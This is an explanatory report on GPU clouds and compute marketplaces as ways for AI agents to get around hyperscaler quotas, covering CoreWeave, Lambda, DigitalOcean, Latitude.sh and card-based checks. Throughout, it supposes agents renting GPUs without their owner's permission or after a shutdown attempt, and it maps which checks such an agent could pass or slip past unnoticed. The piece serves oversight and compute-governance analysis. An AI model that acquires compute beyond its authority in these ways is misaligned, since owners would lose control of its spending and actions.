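# GPU clouds and compute marketplaces as ways around hyperscaler quotas

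## What a GPU quota limits, and where else GPUs can be rented

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs a very large number of calculations at once. Most modern AI systems train and run on GPUs. Servers full of GPUs are expensive, so many users rent them over the internet by the hour or second. The best-known suppliers are three general cloud companies known as hyperscalers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Each sets a quota, which is a cap on how many GPUs one customer's account may run at a time.

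Some people count on GPU quotas to restrain AI agents, though quotas weren't designed for that. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as running code or paying for services, and it can rent computing power much as a person can. If the agent works through an account with a low quota, it cannot run many GPUs there. How well this restrains the agent depends on what exactly the quota limits and who else has GPUs to rent.

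### How a quota works, and why companies set one

AWS sorts its rentable machines into families, and the ones with the big training GPUs belong to the P family. The P quota counts virtual processors (vCPUs), the shares of ordinary processor that come with each machine, rather than GPUs. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* defines the quota as the most vCPUs that an account's running machines of a given family may use in one Region (AWS's term for a group of data centres in one area), so stopped machines do not count.

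AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* uses a P quota of 64 vCPUs as an example. According to Jamison (2026), *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, a p5.4xlarge machine has 16 vCPUs and one H100, an Nvidia GPU common in AI training, while a p5.48xlarge has 192 vCPUs and eight H100s. An account with the 64 vCPU quota can therefore run four p5.4xlarge machines but no p5.48xlarge. A request to launch the larger machine fails, and the customer must cut back or ask for a higher quota, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains. If two p5.4xlarge machines were already running, adding a p5.48xlarge would require a quota of 32 + 192 = 224 vCPUs.

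The number of vCPUs corresponds only loosely to the number of GPUs. By Jamison's figures, 192 vCPUs cover eight H100s in one large machine, twelve in small machines, or sixteen of the older A100s in two p4d.24xlarge machines, all under the same P quota. AWS sets separate quotas for discounted machines that it can interrupt and for capacity that customers reserve for particular dates.

Of the other two hyperscalers, Google Cloud counts the GPUs themselves. According to its *GPU quota*, one kind of H100 machine requires both a regional quota for that GPU model and a global quota for GPUs of every type. Microsoft counts vCPUs against two quotas, one for the machine family and one for the whole region. According to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, machines that the customer has shut down still count toward the quotas until the customer deletes them.

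Cloud companies seem to set quotas mostly to limit fraud and financial losses, judging by the reasons they give. Presland (2025), writing for the cloud company Akamai in *Creating A Clear Cloud with Account Service Limits and Quotas*, describes fraudsters who open their own accounts and others who hijack genuine accounts to start machines the customer didn't want. AWS's *Service Limits* (2020) also mentions malicious attempts to run up a customer's bill. Unpaid bills are probably a large part of the reason too. The French company OVHcloud says it limits projects "for security reasons", but its *How to increase Public Cloud quotas* lists the account's age and paid invoices among the criteria for an increase, which looks much like credit control. Google may ask for an advance payment before it raises a quota.

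Quotas also help prevent accidents. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* describes them as guardrails against provisioning more than the customer needs. Google Cloud uses quotas to ration resources fairly, so that a sudden spike in one customer's usage does not leave others short.

An agent that has gone wrong resembles two of these cases, the hijacked account and the accidental overspend, so a quota does protect against it inside the account. An agent limited to 64 vCPUs cannot start a thousand GPUs there. AWS sets its quotas per account and Region, Microsoft per subscription and region, and Google mostly per project. Google also caps how many projects a user can create, which makes it harder to multiply quotas within Google. But each company's quotas apply only to its own cloud, so a quota of zero at AWS does not limit what the same customer can rent from another provider.

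### Quota, capacity and spending limit

It is easy to mix up a quota with two other things that can stop a rental.

Capacity is the stock of machines that a provider has free at a given moment. Microsoft checks quota and capacity separately, and a post on Microsoft's community site contrasts a quota, "a number on paper", with the hardware in the racks. Raising a customer's quota to 1,000 vCPUs would do nothing if the region had no machines of that type left. At AWS, a customer over quota gets the error InstanceLimitExceeded, while a customer within quota gets InsufficientInstanceCapacity if AWS doesn't have enough machines free. For the second error, AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* recommends, among other steps, waiting a few minutes and trying again. A failed launch is therefore weak evidence that a quota is the cause, since the provider may have run out of machines.

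A GPU quota limits how many processors a customer can use at once, not how much the customer can spend over time. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)* describes a quota as "a credit limit, not a capacity guarantee". The warning about capacity is helpful, but "credit limit" can mislead because a quota doesn't cap spending. Chris Campbell of the reseller World Wide Technology used a price of $5 an hour for Nvidia's B300 in an example quoted in Haranas and Martin (2026), *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*. At that price, four GPUs under a 64-vCPU quota would cost $20 an hour, or $14,400 over a thirty-day month, and the quota would allow them to run the whole time.

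A spending limit, the kind of control that the GPU cloud RunPod applies, caps the bill and lets the number of GPUs vary with their price. A limit of $20 an hour would allow four GPUs at $5 an hour each, or forty at 50 cents. This suits an owner (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) who mainly fears a large bill. Someone worried about how much computing power an agent can gather would want to know the GPU prices first.

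### Who else rents out GPUs

Besides the hyperscalers, GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda rent out GPUs as their main business, from data centres they run. The trade press also calls them neoclouds. Forrester's *Introducing Neocloud And NeoPaaS* defines them as platforms built specifically for AI work, with GPUs and similar chips as their main focus.

A compute marketplace rents out machines owned by other people, called hosts, who may be numerous and unconnected to one another. Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* also distinguishes marketplaces from other providers, including Vast.ai among its case studies but noting that it is "technically a GPU marketplace". Some marketplaces coordinate hosts and payments through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. These marketplaces advertise low prices. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey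 of the field, says that one of them, Akash, reports average savings of 70 to 85 per cent compared with AWS.

The research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking 124 GPU providers in October 2024 and 209 by November 2025, according to *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). These range from hyperscalers to the brokers, platforms and aggregators listed in Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. Quality varies widely. Of the 84 providers that Nanos and colleagues reviewed, 37 earned a rating high enough for a recommendation. Some users compared renting single machines on certain marketplaces to Russian roulette because of problems such as faulty drivers, hardware or networks.

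Access rules have to be checked for each provider, because the type of supplier is a weaker guide than one might expect to how easy it is to become a customer. *Agora* (2025), a paper on GPU pricing, compared six neoclouds with four hyperscalers and found no clean split between the groups in how finely they bill. Finer billing was concentrated in self-serve, flexible offers, which both groups had. A hyperscaler may let anyone sign up on a web page and then set a low quota, while a GPU cloud may publish no quota but require customers to talk to its sales staff.

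### Five gates between a renter and a running GPU

Renters face the same five barriers with any kind of supplier, though a given provider may not have all five.

1. Opening an account. This can mean a web form that takes a minute, or an application that a salesperson reads and may turn down.

2. Proving identity. An identity check, often called KYC for "know your customer", establishes who the customer is, for example from a government document. The practice comes from banking, where it serves against money laundering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments require it of large cloud providers, for customers above a set amount of computing power. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud are the paper's examples, and small rentals would fall below the threshold.

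3. Paying. The renter needs a payment method that the provider accepts: a saved card, a card number issued to the agent, prepaid credit or a cryptocurrency wallet. *The Agent Economy* (2026) takes it that centralised clouds "require human payment methods" and sketches an alternative in which agents bid for GPUs from their own wallets. That seems to put the difficulty in slightly the wrong place. A card number works the same whoever enters it, unless the bank or the provider asks the cardholder to confirm, so much depends on what the agent already holds.

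4. Staying under a limit. At a hyperscaler this is the quota. Elsewhere it may be a spending limit, the balance of prepaid credit, or nothing beyond what the customer can pay.

5. Finding free capacity. In June 2026 Haranas and Martin described businesses' demand for AI GPUs as "far outweighing supply", and a renter who has passed the first four gates can still find nothing to rent. Some providers that Nanos and colleagues looked at in 2025 had sold out completely and had no plans to add machines.

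The gates partly overlap. A bank issues a payment card in someone's name, so the payment gate can double as a weak identity check, and prepaid credit is both a payment method and a limit. It still helps to separate the gates, because the first two concern who the renter is and the last two concern how much the renter gets. A hyperscaler's quota is one version of the fourth gate.

### Whose agent, and with whose permission?

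"Can an agent avoid the quota?" runs together three situations that have little in common except the GPUs.

In the first case, the owner wants a model trained, gives the agent a budget and lets it choose the suppliers. If AWS refuses the launch, the quota is only an inconvenience. The agent can rent from a GPU cloud instead without anyone losing control, just as a company's purchasing department might switch suppliers. Products for this already exist. *Can't Afford an Expensive GPU?* (Pereira, 2026) describes GPU rental through the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The owner can help at every check by supplying a document or confirming a payment.

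The second situation is less clear-cut. The agent rents GPUs with a payment method that the owner gave it for something else, such as a card number for buying datasets. The owner never approved this use, and perhaps never thought to forbid it. The funds and the name on the card are real, but the owner isn't involved in the purchase, so the most important checks are those that bring the owner in, such as a request for an identity document or a bank's request to confirm the payment.

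In the third situation, the agent rents GPUs after its owner has forbidden it to or has tried to shut it down. It cannot ask the owner for help with any check without giving itself away, so it can use only credentials and money that the owner has failed to withdraw or that came from elsewhere. People tend to have this situation in mind when they treat quotas as a safety measure, but evidence from the first situation is of little use in assessing it. A smooth rental with a cooperative owner shows that the provider will serve agents, but the agent might not have managed it alone.

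A provider often cannot tell the three apart. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI agents, observes that an organisation dealing with a customer's agent does not know whether the customer authorised it or how far that authority goes. An identity check does not fix this. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) distinguishes an agent's identity, including which legal person stands behind it, from its authority, meaning which accounts or wallets it may use and up to what amount. A provider could correctly verify the owner's passport and still rent the agent eight H100s without the owner's knowledge.

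*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes closing the gap with registered agents that carry a credential stating what the customer has authorised. A request beyond that scope would be refused or referred back to the customer. However, this protection would work only at organisations that require such credentials, and an agent looking for GPUs could try other providers.

Whether it can rent any GPU elsewhere is a fairly easy test to pass, because one supplier with all five gates open for one machine is enough, however strict the others are. Renting as many as it wants is much harder, and money is likely to run short early. At $5 per GPU-hour, a card with $1,000 on it pays for one GPU for a little over eight days, or for 200 GPUs for one hour. Campbell's example was a year's use of 1,000 B300s, which he put at $45 million.

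Renting from many suppliers could get around each one's limit, but unlike machines in a large cluster, those belonging to scattered hosts generally communicate over the public internet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that a job with heavy communication between machines could take much longer this way, even at a lower price per machine. Training a large model typically requires such communication. Scattered GPUs may do nearly as well as the same number in one building when the job is to run many separate copies of a model that fits on one machine.

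## CoreWeave: access by sales approval

CoreWeave, founded in 2017 and listed on Nasdaq since March 2025, is a GPU cloud that sells mainly to AI companies and other businesses. It decides whether to accept a customer before opening an account, and only accepted customers get a quota.

### Becoming a customer

Once CoreWeave has approved a new customer account, which it calls an organisation, its sales team emails an invitation to the person who created it, according to CoreWeave's activation guide. That person clicks "Activate" to reach the Cloud Console, the website where customers manage their machines. The first user becomes an administrator by default and can invite everyone else. CoreWeave doesn't vet these later users.

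Only the approval and the invitation require a person at CoreWeave. These are enough to stop an agent that has only a payment method, because a card number wouldn't help at any step. CoreWeave bills customers based on their contract terms and metered usage, so the contract comes before the payment.

The onboarding guides list no criteria, so it is hard to tell how demanding the approval is. A salesperson presumably checks that the customer exists, can pay and will order enough to justify the sale, which would filter out most small or anonymous buyers. But this is a commercial check, so it probably works worst when the agent's owner is a real company. If an agent applied in the company's name without permission, the company would still look like a good customer. The owner might find out only when a salesperson phoned or a contract needed signing.

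### What a customer can buy, and how

Approved customers get machines under four capacity plans. CoreWeave (2026) announced two of them, Flex Reservations and Spot, in March. The table is based on CoreWeave's guide to the plans.

| Plan | What the customer gets | How the customer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved Instances | Machines held for a fixed term, at a flat rate whether busy or idle | Through a CoreWeave account executive |
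| Flex Reservations | Machines held for a baseline fee, plus a usage fee for the hours they run | Through a CoreWeave account executive |
| On-Demand | Extra machines if CoreWeave has any free, billed by use | By using more than the organisation has reserved |
| Spot | Unused machines at a reduced rate, which CoreWeave can take back at any time | Self-service, for existing customers |

On-Demand charges could surprise an owner, because a reservation commits the customer to a minimum payment but doesn't cap the bill. Every 30 seconds, CoreWeave's billing system assigns the organisation's usage to its Reserved Instances first, then to Flex, and bills the rest at the On-Demand rate. If a company has reserved ten machines and an agent starts two more, the company pays extra for them, provided the quota and the supply of machines allow them to start.

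Starting Spot machines doesn't require talking to anyone. CoreWeave's Capacity Finder tool ranks its zones by how likely they are to have Spot machines free, and according to the company's release notes, a version that software can query has been in beta since September 2026. An agent could therefore find and start spare GPUs unaided, but only from inside an organisation.

### How CoreWeave's quotas work

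According to its page on limits, CoreWeave uses quotas to ensure fair usage and prevent abuse, and sets them by the customer's subscription plan. It counts nodes, which are whole servers, whereas AWS counts vCPUs.

Each quota applies to one organisation, one instance type (a model of server), one compute class ("default" or "spot") and one zone. CoreWeave's quota guide gives the example of an organisation with separate default and spot quotas for a server type with eight H100s in the same zone. An owner has to add up all the quotas to find the most that the organisation could run. With a quota of 10 for each class in each of two zones, it could run 40 of these servers, or 320 H100s.

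Customers arrange their nodes in node pools, which are groups of identical servers with a target size. Whenever someone sets that target, CoreWeave's software calculates the headroom, which is the quota minus all the nodes the organisation already has assigned or queued under it. If the request is larger than the headroom, the software queues as many nodes as fit and discards the rest, whereas at AWS the whole request would fail.

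The guide describes two node pools with the same server type, class and zone. Each can grow to 10 nodes, but they share a quota of 10. An autoscaler, which is software that adds nodes as work piles up, could request 20 nodes in total. If the first pool already has 10 nodes, the second gets an over-quota error and no nodes. If the first has 6 and the autoscaler requests 10 for the second, the second gets 4 and the autoscaler discards the request for the other 6.

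In that case, the second pool's quota status reads "Under", because some of its nodes went into the queue. The status reads "Over" only when there was no headroom at all, so an owner who watched it for signs of an agent overreaching would miss the partial grant. The software also logs an event when a request reaches the limit, which is the better place to look.

GB200 servers come in groups of 18, joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Each group forms a rack of 72 GPUs. When CoreWeave cuts a request for these servers down to the headroom, it also rounds down to whole groups. An organisation with a quota of 40 and nothing running that asks for 50 servers gets 36, which is two groups. A further request gets nothing, because the remaining headroom of 4 is less than 18.

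So the smallest number of GPUs that a capped GB200 request can produce is 72. At the earlier example price of $5 per GPU-hour, they would cost $360 an hour, and $1,000 would last less than three hours. An owner cannot use the quota to limit an agent to a few GB200s, because the lowest quota that allows any is 18, which allows a full rack.

Customers request a higher quota through a support ticket. CoreWeave asks for the server type, number of nodes, zones, dates and a summary of the workload, such as whether it is training or inference (running a trained model). An agent with access to the organisation's support account could write all of this convincingly. CoreWeave still decides whether to approve the request, but neither its quota guide nor its capacity plan guide mentions confirming the request with the organisation's administrator.

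### What an agent can do inside an approved organisation

Once CoreWeave has approved an organisation, nearly all of the work can be automated. A user creates an API token, a secret string that software uses to prove which account it acts for, and programs can then create, change and delete clusters of servers. Terraform, a widely used tool that builds infrastructure from configuration files, can do this too. CoreWeave has supported both methods since February 2025.

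CoreWeave also publishes CoreWeave Skills, which let Claude Code and other compatible agents carry out tasks such as creating a cluster and a node pool, according to its introductory guide. An agent may not be able to get through the sales process alone, but CoreWeave plainly expects agents to operate accounts afterwards.

Inside an organisation, the agent needs an access token but no payment method. The charges go on the company's invoice, so there is no card payment that a bank might ask the owner to confirm. If the owner gave the agent a token for deploying one model and the agent used it to start a dozen extra servers, the owner would find out only from the usage records or the bill.

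The quota, the supply of available machines and the permissions on the agent's credentials still limit what it can do. Administrators can set policies on which users may create clusters, manage other users or view billing, but a separate system controls permissions within a cluster. An owner who stops an agent from creating clusters may therefore not have stopped it from enlarging a node pool in an existing cluster.

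### The lighter entrance through Weights & Biases

The public "Sign up" link on CoreWeave's website leads to Forge, a set of tools for developing AI models that CoreWeave launched on 30 September 2026. The infrastructure business, which rents out the servers, has a separate login (CoreWeave, 2026), so CoreWeave doesn't appear to offer self-service sign-up for GPU servers as of late 2026. Forge's services also run on GPUs, however, and some have much lighter requirements for new customers.

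Many of these services come from Weights & Biases, a CoreWeave subsidiary whose software helps developers track their training runs. In October 2025 it added Serverless RL, a service for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training reinforces the attempts that score well. "Serverless" means that the customer doesn't set up any machines. CoreWeave (2025) announced that the service could scale to dozens of GPUs and required only a Weights & Biases account and an API key.

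Customers need only an account and a key to use dozens of GPUs, but they can't use them freely, which limits how much the service lets them bypass sales approval. According to Weights & Biases, the service trains a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that adjusts an existing model, on clusters it manages. An agent could use it to make an open model better at a particular task, but not to train a large model from scratch or run an unrelated program.

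Serverless Inference is similarly narrow. It sells the output of openly available models by the token (a short piece of text) and can also run a customer's own adapter on top of certain models. Keith Townsend, a technology adviser, found this unusual in The CTO Advisor's *CoreWeave's Second Trick* (2026), because the big clouds' services he had evaluated often made customers pay for dedicated machines to run a customised model. An agent could therefore use a customised model without renting a GPU, and that use would not count against a quota on GPU servers.

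Money is the main limit on these services. Weights & Biases requires prepayment for paid inference and caps spending by account type: $100 a month on the Free plan, $6,000 a month on Pro and $700,000 a year on Enterprise. Free customers can raise their cap by upgrading, while Pro and Enterprise customers have to request an increase, which staff review manually. As a rough comparison, $6,000 would rent fewer than two GPUs for a full month at $5 per GPU-hour, though the service sells tokens rather than GPU time.

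The caps apply to reinforcement learning indirectly. Training itself is free during the public preview, but the service charges for the tokens that the model produces in its attempts. Weights & Biases also limits each user to 2,000 simultaneous requests and each project to 6,000 by default, and offers the services only in certain countries.

Dedicated Inference gives the customer more control. According to CoreWeave's overview, the customer uploads a complete model and chooses the type of GPU, while CoreWeave operates the cluster and charges by the GPU-hour or by the node. The model has to work with one of the supported serving programs, so the customer still can't use the GPU for arbitrary work. CoreWeave's *Compare Serverless Inference, Dedicated Inference, and Inference on CKS* directs customers who need their own serving software to the ordinary clusters. Although the website lists Dedicated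 Inference under Forge, it probably requires an approved organisation, because the uploaded model sits in CoreWeave's storage system, where an organisation's administrators control access.

Sandboxes come closest to renting a GPU outright. A sandbox is an isolated environment where customers or their agents can run their own code. CoreWeave (2026) announced them in May and promised that researchers with an existing Weights & Biases key could start within minutes, without their own cluster. CoreWeave's *Sandbox configuration* shows how to request a GPU and includes an example that runs the customer's own training script. On machines that CoreWeave manages, customers can't choose the type of GPU, but they can otherwise use it for general work.

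According to Weights & Biases' *Serverless Sandboxes*, the service is in public preview and the company enables it individually for organisations that write to support and ask, a condition the announcement left out. A person therefore still has to approve access, though that is presumably an easier decision than whether to sign a contract. CoreWeave's product page for sandboxes, which dates from after the launch of Forge, advertises environments that start in seconds and doesn't mention having to request access. If the condition has lapsed, or lapses when the preview ends, an agent with a Forge account and a way to pay could run its own code on a CoreWeave GPU without dealing with the sales team.

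## Lambda, DigitalOcean and Latitude.sh: checking the customer through the payment card

CoreWeave approves each new customer before opening an account. Lambda, DigitalOcean and Latitude.sh let people sign up on a web page, and software decides whether a new customer may start a machine. Its main evidence is the payment method. Banks generally verify a person's identity before issuing a credit card, so the card serves as a weak identity check.

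### Lambda's card rules

Lambda, based in San Jose, California, requires customers to add a credit card before they can launch anything, according to its *Managing billing* page as of July 2026. It then charges the card $10 as a test and refunds the money within a few days. The test fails if the bank declines the charge or the customer enters the wrong security code or ZIP code.

Lambda accepts only major credit cards, not debit or prepaid cards. It gives no reason, but its billing may be why. Lambda invoices customers weekly for the previous week's usage, so it in effect lends each of them up to a week of GPU time. A prepaid card might hold enough for the $10 test but be empty by the time the invoice arrives. With a credit card, a bank has at least approved the holder for some borrowing.

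Lambda also treats a purchase as suspicious if the customer is connected to a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. Lambda mentions only VPNs, but fraud software also tends to flag connections from data centres, where agents often run, so an agent might look suspicious even without a VPN.

Lambda also requires purchases to come from a supported country. The list includes the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and nearly all of the European Union. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Lambda added Norway, Puerto Rico, Turkey and Romania, and dropped Saudi Arabia and Lithuania. Romania had previously been the only EU country it excluded. Whether an agent passes this check depends almost entirely on where its owner lives and banks.

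As of August 2025, an account also needed a billing address before it could launch new machines, according to Lambda's *Billing*. Lambda calculates sales tax from the address, and it rejected cards whose billing ZIP code didn't match the one the customer entered. The ZIP code check helps against a thief who has only the card number, but an agent that already fills in forms for its owner probably knows the address.

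Lambda doesn't publish a limit on how many machines one account can run, but it may well have one, perhaps lower for new accounts. According to its July 2025 FAQ, customers can start several machines, on the website or through software, each with one, two, four or eight GPUs.

Without a known quota, the clearest limit is the penalty for not paying, which takes effect late. At the earlier example price of $5 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU machine costs $6,720 for a full week, and the $10 test doesn't show whether the card can cover that. Under the August 2025 rules, Lambda could suspend an account after four failed attempts to charge the card. It could then shut down the machines, delete the files, ban the customer permanently and send the debt to collectors.

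The threat of debt collection deters people who care about their credit record. If an agent rented the machines without permission, its owner would get the demands for payment. A low card limit might block the payment only after the agent had used the GPUs, so the owner couldn't rely on it to contain the agent.

### DigitalOcean: payment details as identity

DigitalOcean is a general cloud company, much smaller than the hyperscalers, that rents out GPUs alongside ordinary servers. Unusually, it says openly in *Payment Methods* that it uses payment details "to verify your identity" and so protect itself against spammers and bots.

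Unlike Lambda, DigitalOcean accepts debit cards, but it refuses prepaid, virtual and Electron cards (Electron is a basic kind of debit card). A virtual card is a card number that a bank or payment company can issue, without a plastic card, for a particular purpose or user. DigitalOcean may also ask the bank to verify that it issued the card and can authorise charges.

DigitalOcean customers can also pay without entering a card, by using PayPal, Google Pay, Apple Pay, Alipay or Link, which stores a customer's cards for use on many sites. Some customers with US bank accounts can pay by direct debit after logging in to their bank or reporting the amounts of two tiny deposits from DigitalOcean. In most of these cases, a bank or payment company has some record of who the customer is.

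Stablecoin payments make it harder to verify a customer's identity. DigitalOcean offers them to a limited group of customers, who enter a name and address, connect a wallet and make an initial payment of $25, which counts towards later bills. Connecting a wallet shows that the customer controls some money, but it doesn't confirm the name they entered.

Vultr, another general cloud company, similarly tells customers that a valid payment method "verifies your identity", though it accepts cryptocurrency through the payment company BitPay. BitPay may check some payers itself. Still, both cloud companies seem to mean something looser than KYC, namely that someone with money to lose is behind the account, which makes it expensive to open thousands of accounts.

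DigitalOcean normally charges customers on the first of each month for the previous month's usage. According to its *Billing* page, it charges earlier if the balance reaches an amount that depends on the account's tier. The early charge limits how much credit DigitalOcean extends and could alert an owner who watches the card statement, but an overspend too small to trigger it might go unnoticed for weeks.

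### Latitude.sh: a document or $100

Latitude.sh rents out whole physical servers, including some with GPUs, and restricts what new accounts can do until it has verified them. Customers first add a credit card, on which Latitude.sh places a temporary $5 hold. To unlock the whole platform, they then either upload a government-issued identity document through Stripe Identity, a verification service, or add $100 of credit.

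Accepting either a passport or a $100 prepayment makes more sense as a way to prevent abuse than as a way to know the customer, because Latitude.sh learns very different things from each. A spammer who needs fifty accounts would have to find fifty documents or $5,000, while an honest customer loses nothing by paying in advance for servers they intend to use.

An agent with its owner's card could choose the credit and never need the document. The customer can pay the $100 in cryptocurrency, but the published steps require a card first, so a crypto wallet alone wouldn't be enough. If the agent put the $100 on the card, the owner would probably see the charge, though perhaps only on the next statement.

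Latitude.sh then gives new accounts on hourly plans a spending limit of $100, which rises to $500 with consistent payments. Customers who want more must contact the sales team. At $5 per GPU-hour, $100 would pay for an eight-GPU server for two and a half hours, and $500 for twelve and a half. Latitude.sh doesn't specify whether the limit applies to a day, a month or the unpaid balance, which greatly affects how much compute an agent could rent over time.

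Judging by their published rules, Latitude.sh still protects an inattentive owner better than Lambda does. Its limit is low and explicit, and a person reviews the account once it goes over $500. But this is a commercial check, like CoreWeave's, so a customer who had paid every bill would probably pass it. RunPod relies much more on prepaid credit to limit what an account can use.

### What the card check proves

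When a provider tests a card, the bank confirms that the account exists and can take a small charge. The provider may also learn whether the security code and ZIP code are right. It can reasonably conclude that some bank knows the cardholder. It doesn't learn who typed the number, whether the cardholder was present, or whether the cardholder wants to rent a GPU.

Checking the card works well enough against the frauds that worry cloud companies most. Someone with a stolen card number may not know the ZIP code, and someone opening accounts in bulk soon runs out of cards. Some providers make bulk sign-ups harder still by tying each card to one account. Alibaba Cloud does this and also refuses prepaid, virtual and gift cards, according to its *Payment FAQ*.

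An agent using its owner's genuine card looks nothing like these frauds, because the card is in good standing and every detail matches. DigitalOcean hopes to keep out bots by verifying identity, but here it would correctly identify the owner and let the bot in. Like a passport check, a card check doesn't establish whether the owner agreed to the rental.

An owner who did agree can add the card personally and give the agent an account key, so the agent never needs to handle the card.

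If the owner instead gave the agent a card for buying datasets and the agent decides to rent GPUs, much depends on the type of card. A careful owner might have issued a prepaid virtual card with $50 on it, which Lambda and DigitalOcean both refuse. An owner who saved their main credit card in the agent's browser would not have this protection, because providers prefer that kind of card.

Prepaid and virtual cards are often the safest kind to give an agent, because the owner can keep the amount small and cancel the card without disturbing anything else. Refusing them makes it harder for an agent with such a card to rent without approval. But an owner who approves of a rental from DigitalOcean may have to connect an ordinary card or bank account instead, which puts more money at risk.

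An owner who has forbidden the rental or tried to shut the agent down could cancel the card, which would stop the agent from opening more accounts with it. But at a provider that bills after use, machines already running might continue until the provider gave up on charging the card. The owner would also need to find the account and shut the machines down, or ask the provider to do it.

### When 3-D Secure brings a person back in

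3-D Secure adds to the ordinary card check by having the provider ask the bank to authenticate the payment. The bank may then ask the cardholder to confirm it. OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined* mentions two common methods, a one-time code and an approval in the bank's app. If the cardholder doesn't respond, the payment fails. If an agent is using the card without the cardholder's knowledge, this may be the first check to warn them.

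Genesis Cloud, a GPU cloud, accepts only cards with 3-D Secure to prevent fraud, according to Panchal's *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services* (April 2025). By default, it also refused prepaid cards and cards already in use on another Genesis Cloud account, though customers could ask support for an exception.

Even when a provider requires a card with 3-D Secure, the bank can approve a payment without contacting the cardholder if it judges the risk to be low. A cardholder who often buys cloud services might look like a low risk.

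When the bank does ask the card's owner to confirm, the request mentions a payment but not GPUs. Genesis Cloud tests each card with a $1 hold. An owner who confirmed the hold would learn that someone was adding the card at Genesis Cloud, but not how many machines that person would rent. The confirmation is most useful if the owner has never heard of the provider and refuses for that reason.

Providers can usually charge a saved card without a new confirmation because the cardholder isn't present. The owner therefore usually has to confirm through 3-D Secure when someone adds a card, but rarely afterwards. If the owner set up an account last year and the agent has a key to it, the agent can start another eight GPUs without triggering a card check. Lambda charges for them up to a week later.

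One exception came after Lambda moved to a new billing system, when some customers received emails about payments that had failed because they required 3-D Secure. Lambda told them that a valid card should work in the next billing cycle, or that they could log in, re-enter the card and complete the authentication. An owner might happen to discover a forgotten rental this way.

Some providers routinely charge cards that don't support 3-D Secure. Raff Technologies, a small cloud company, explains in *Billing* that its software detects whether a new card supports 3-D Secure. If the card doesn't, Raff can charge it without further authentication and puts the customer on automatic billing. Raff also accepts prepaid cards, which shows how much card rules differ between providers.

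The confirmation also has to reach a person. Some owners let an agent read their email or text messages, so the agent would also see a one-time code sent there. Approval in a banking app on a phone that the agent can't control is much better evidence that the owner was involved. The provider can't tell from a successful payment which of these happened.

### The shortage of GPUs in 2026

A renter who passes every payment check still has to find a free machine, which became difficult in 2026. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's September review of GPU clouds, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). The shortage had persisted while the number of providers the firm tracked grew from 209 the previous November to 323.

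"Zero" probably overstates the problem for small renters. The review rates managed clusters, which are groups of connected servers that the provider maintains, and is written for readers with at least seven figures to spend. Lambda stayed in its Silver tier, but that rating doesn't show whether Lambda had even one GPU free at a given time.

Other evidence concerns smaller rentals. SemiAnalysis found in April that providers had sold all their on-demand capacity, according to 2ooks' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a summary of its article. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* listed 26 providers as "Unavailable" in June, but the category includes both sold-out companies and some that hadn't launched or served only governments.

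Lambda's backlog of unfulfilled orders grew from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, according to a letter to investors that the Wall Street Journal obtained, as reported in Chinese in 信報財經新聞's *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元*. The AI company Anthropic could account for the whole increase. It agreed to a six-year, $35 billion deal with Lambda at the end of August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*.

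That deal averages about $5.8 billion a year. A customer who ran one eight-GPU machine all year at $5 per GPU-hour would pay about $350,000, so Lambda would need more than 16,000 such customers to match it. The deal gives Lambda a strong reason to put its effort into large contracts, though it doesn't take machines away from small renters today, because another company is still building the Texas data centre that Anthropic will use.

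Lambda's GPU financing has a similar effect. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor*, reports that the loan funds a contract with Nvidia, which is also Lambda's supplier and largest customer. Later in August, Lambda raised about $1 billion more for GPUs that Microsoft will lease. Stanciuc (2026), in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*, points out that the lenders are relying on Microsoft to keep paying. Lenders can't rely in the same way on customers who rent by the minute and can leave at any time.

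The Microsoft lease also complicates the idea of GPU clouds as a way around hyperscaler quotas. Lambda owns the leased GPUs, but Microsoft will decide who uses them. If Microsoft rents any of them out through Azure, customers will need Azure quota to use them.

Lambda sets some machines aside for small customers. In 2025 it said its on-demand prices were higher than its reserved prices because it had to maintain excess capacity at all times. It didn't disclose how much, and it has presumably become more tempted since then to reserve more of that capacity for large customers.

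Desai's *GPU Quota vs Capacity* lists two GPU types that customers can rent on demand from Crusoe, another GPU cloud: the L40S and one version of the A100, both first come, first served. The H100, B200 and other more powerful GPUs require a reservation negotiated with Crusoe's sales team, much as at CoreWeave.

An agent that passes Lambda's card check can probably still get a GPU from time to time, since on-demand customers give machines back at all hours. Crusoe advises customers to keep trying when nothing is free, and software can do that continuously. But the agent can't count on getting a particular GPU model, and many GPUs at once would be hard to find. Even if it found several machines, the connection between them would be slow for training a large model. Lambda's FAQ gave the maximum speed as 10 gigabits per second in 2025.

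For now, the shortage probably does more than the card check to stop a well-funded agent from renting GPUs on a large scale. But it wasn't designed as a safeguard, and it will ease if supply catches up with demand. It also doesn't protect machines that other customers have already rented, because an agent that broke in wouldn't need a payment method or an unrented machine. Nanos and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who warned in a post on 1 September 2026 that rogue agents will try to take over a GPU cloud to run more copies of themselves.

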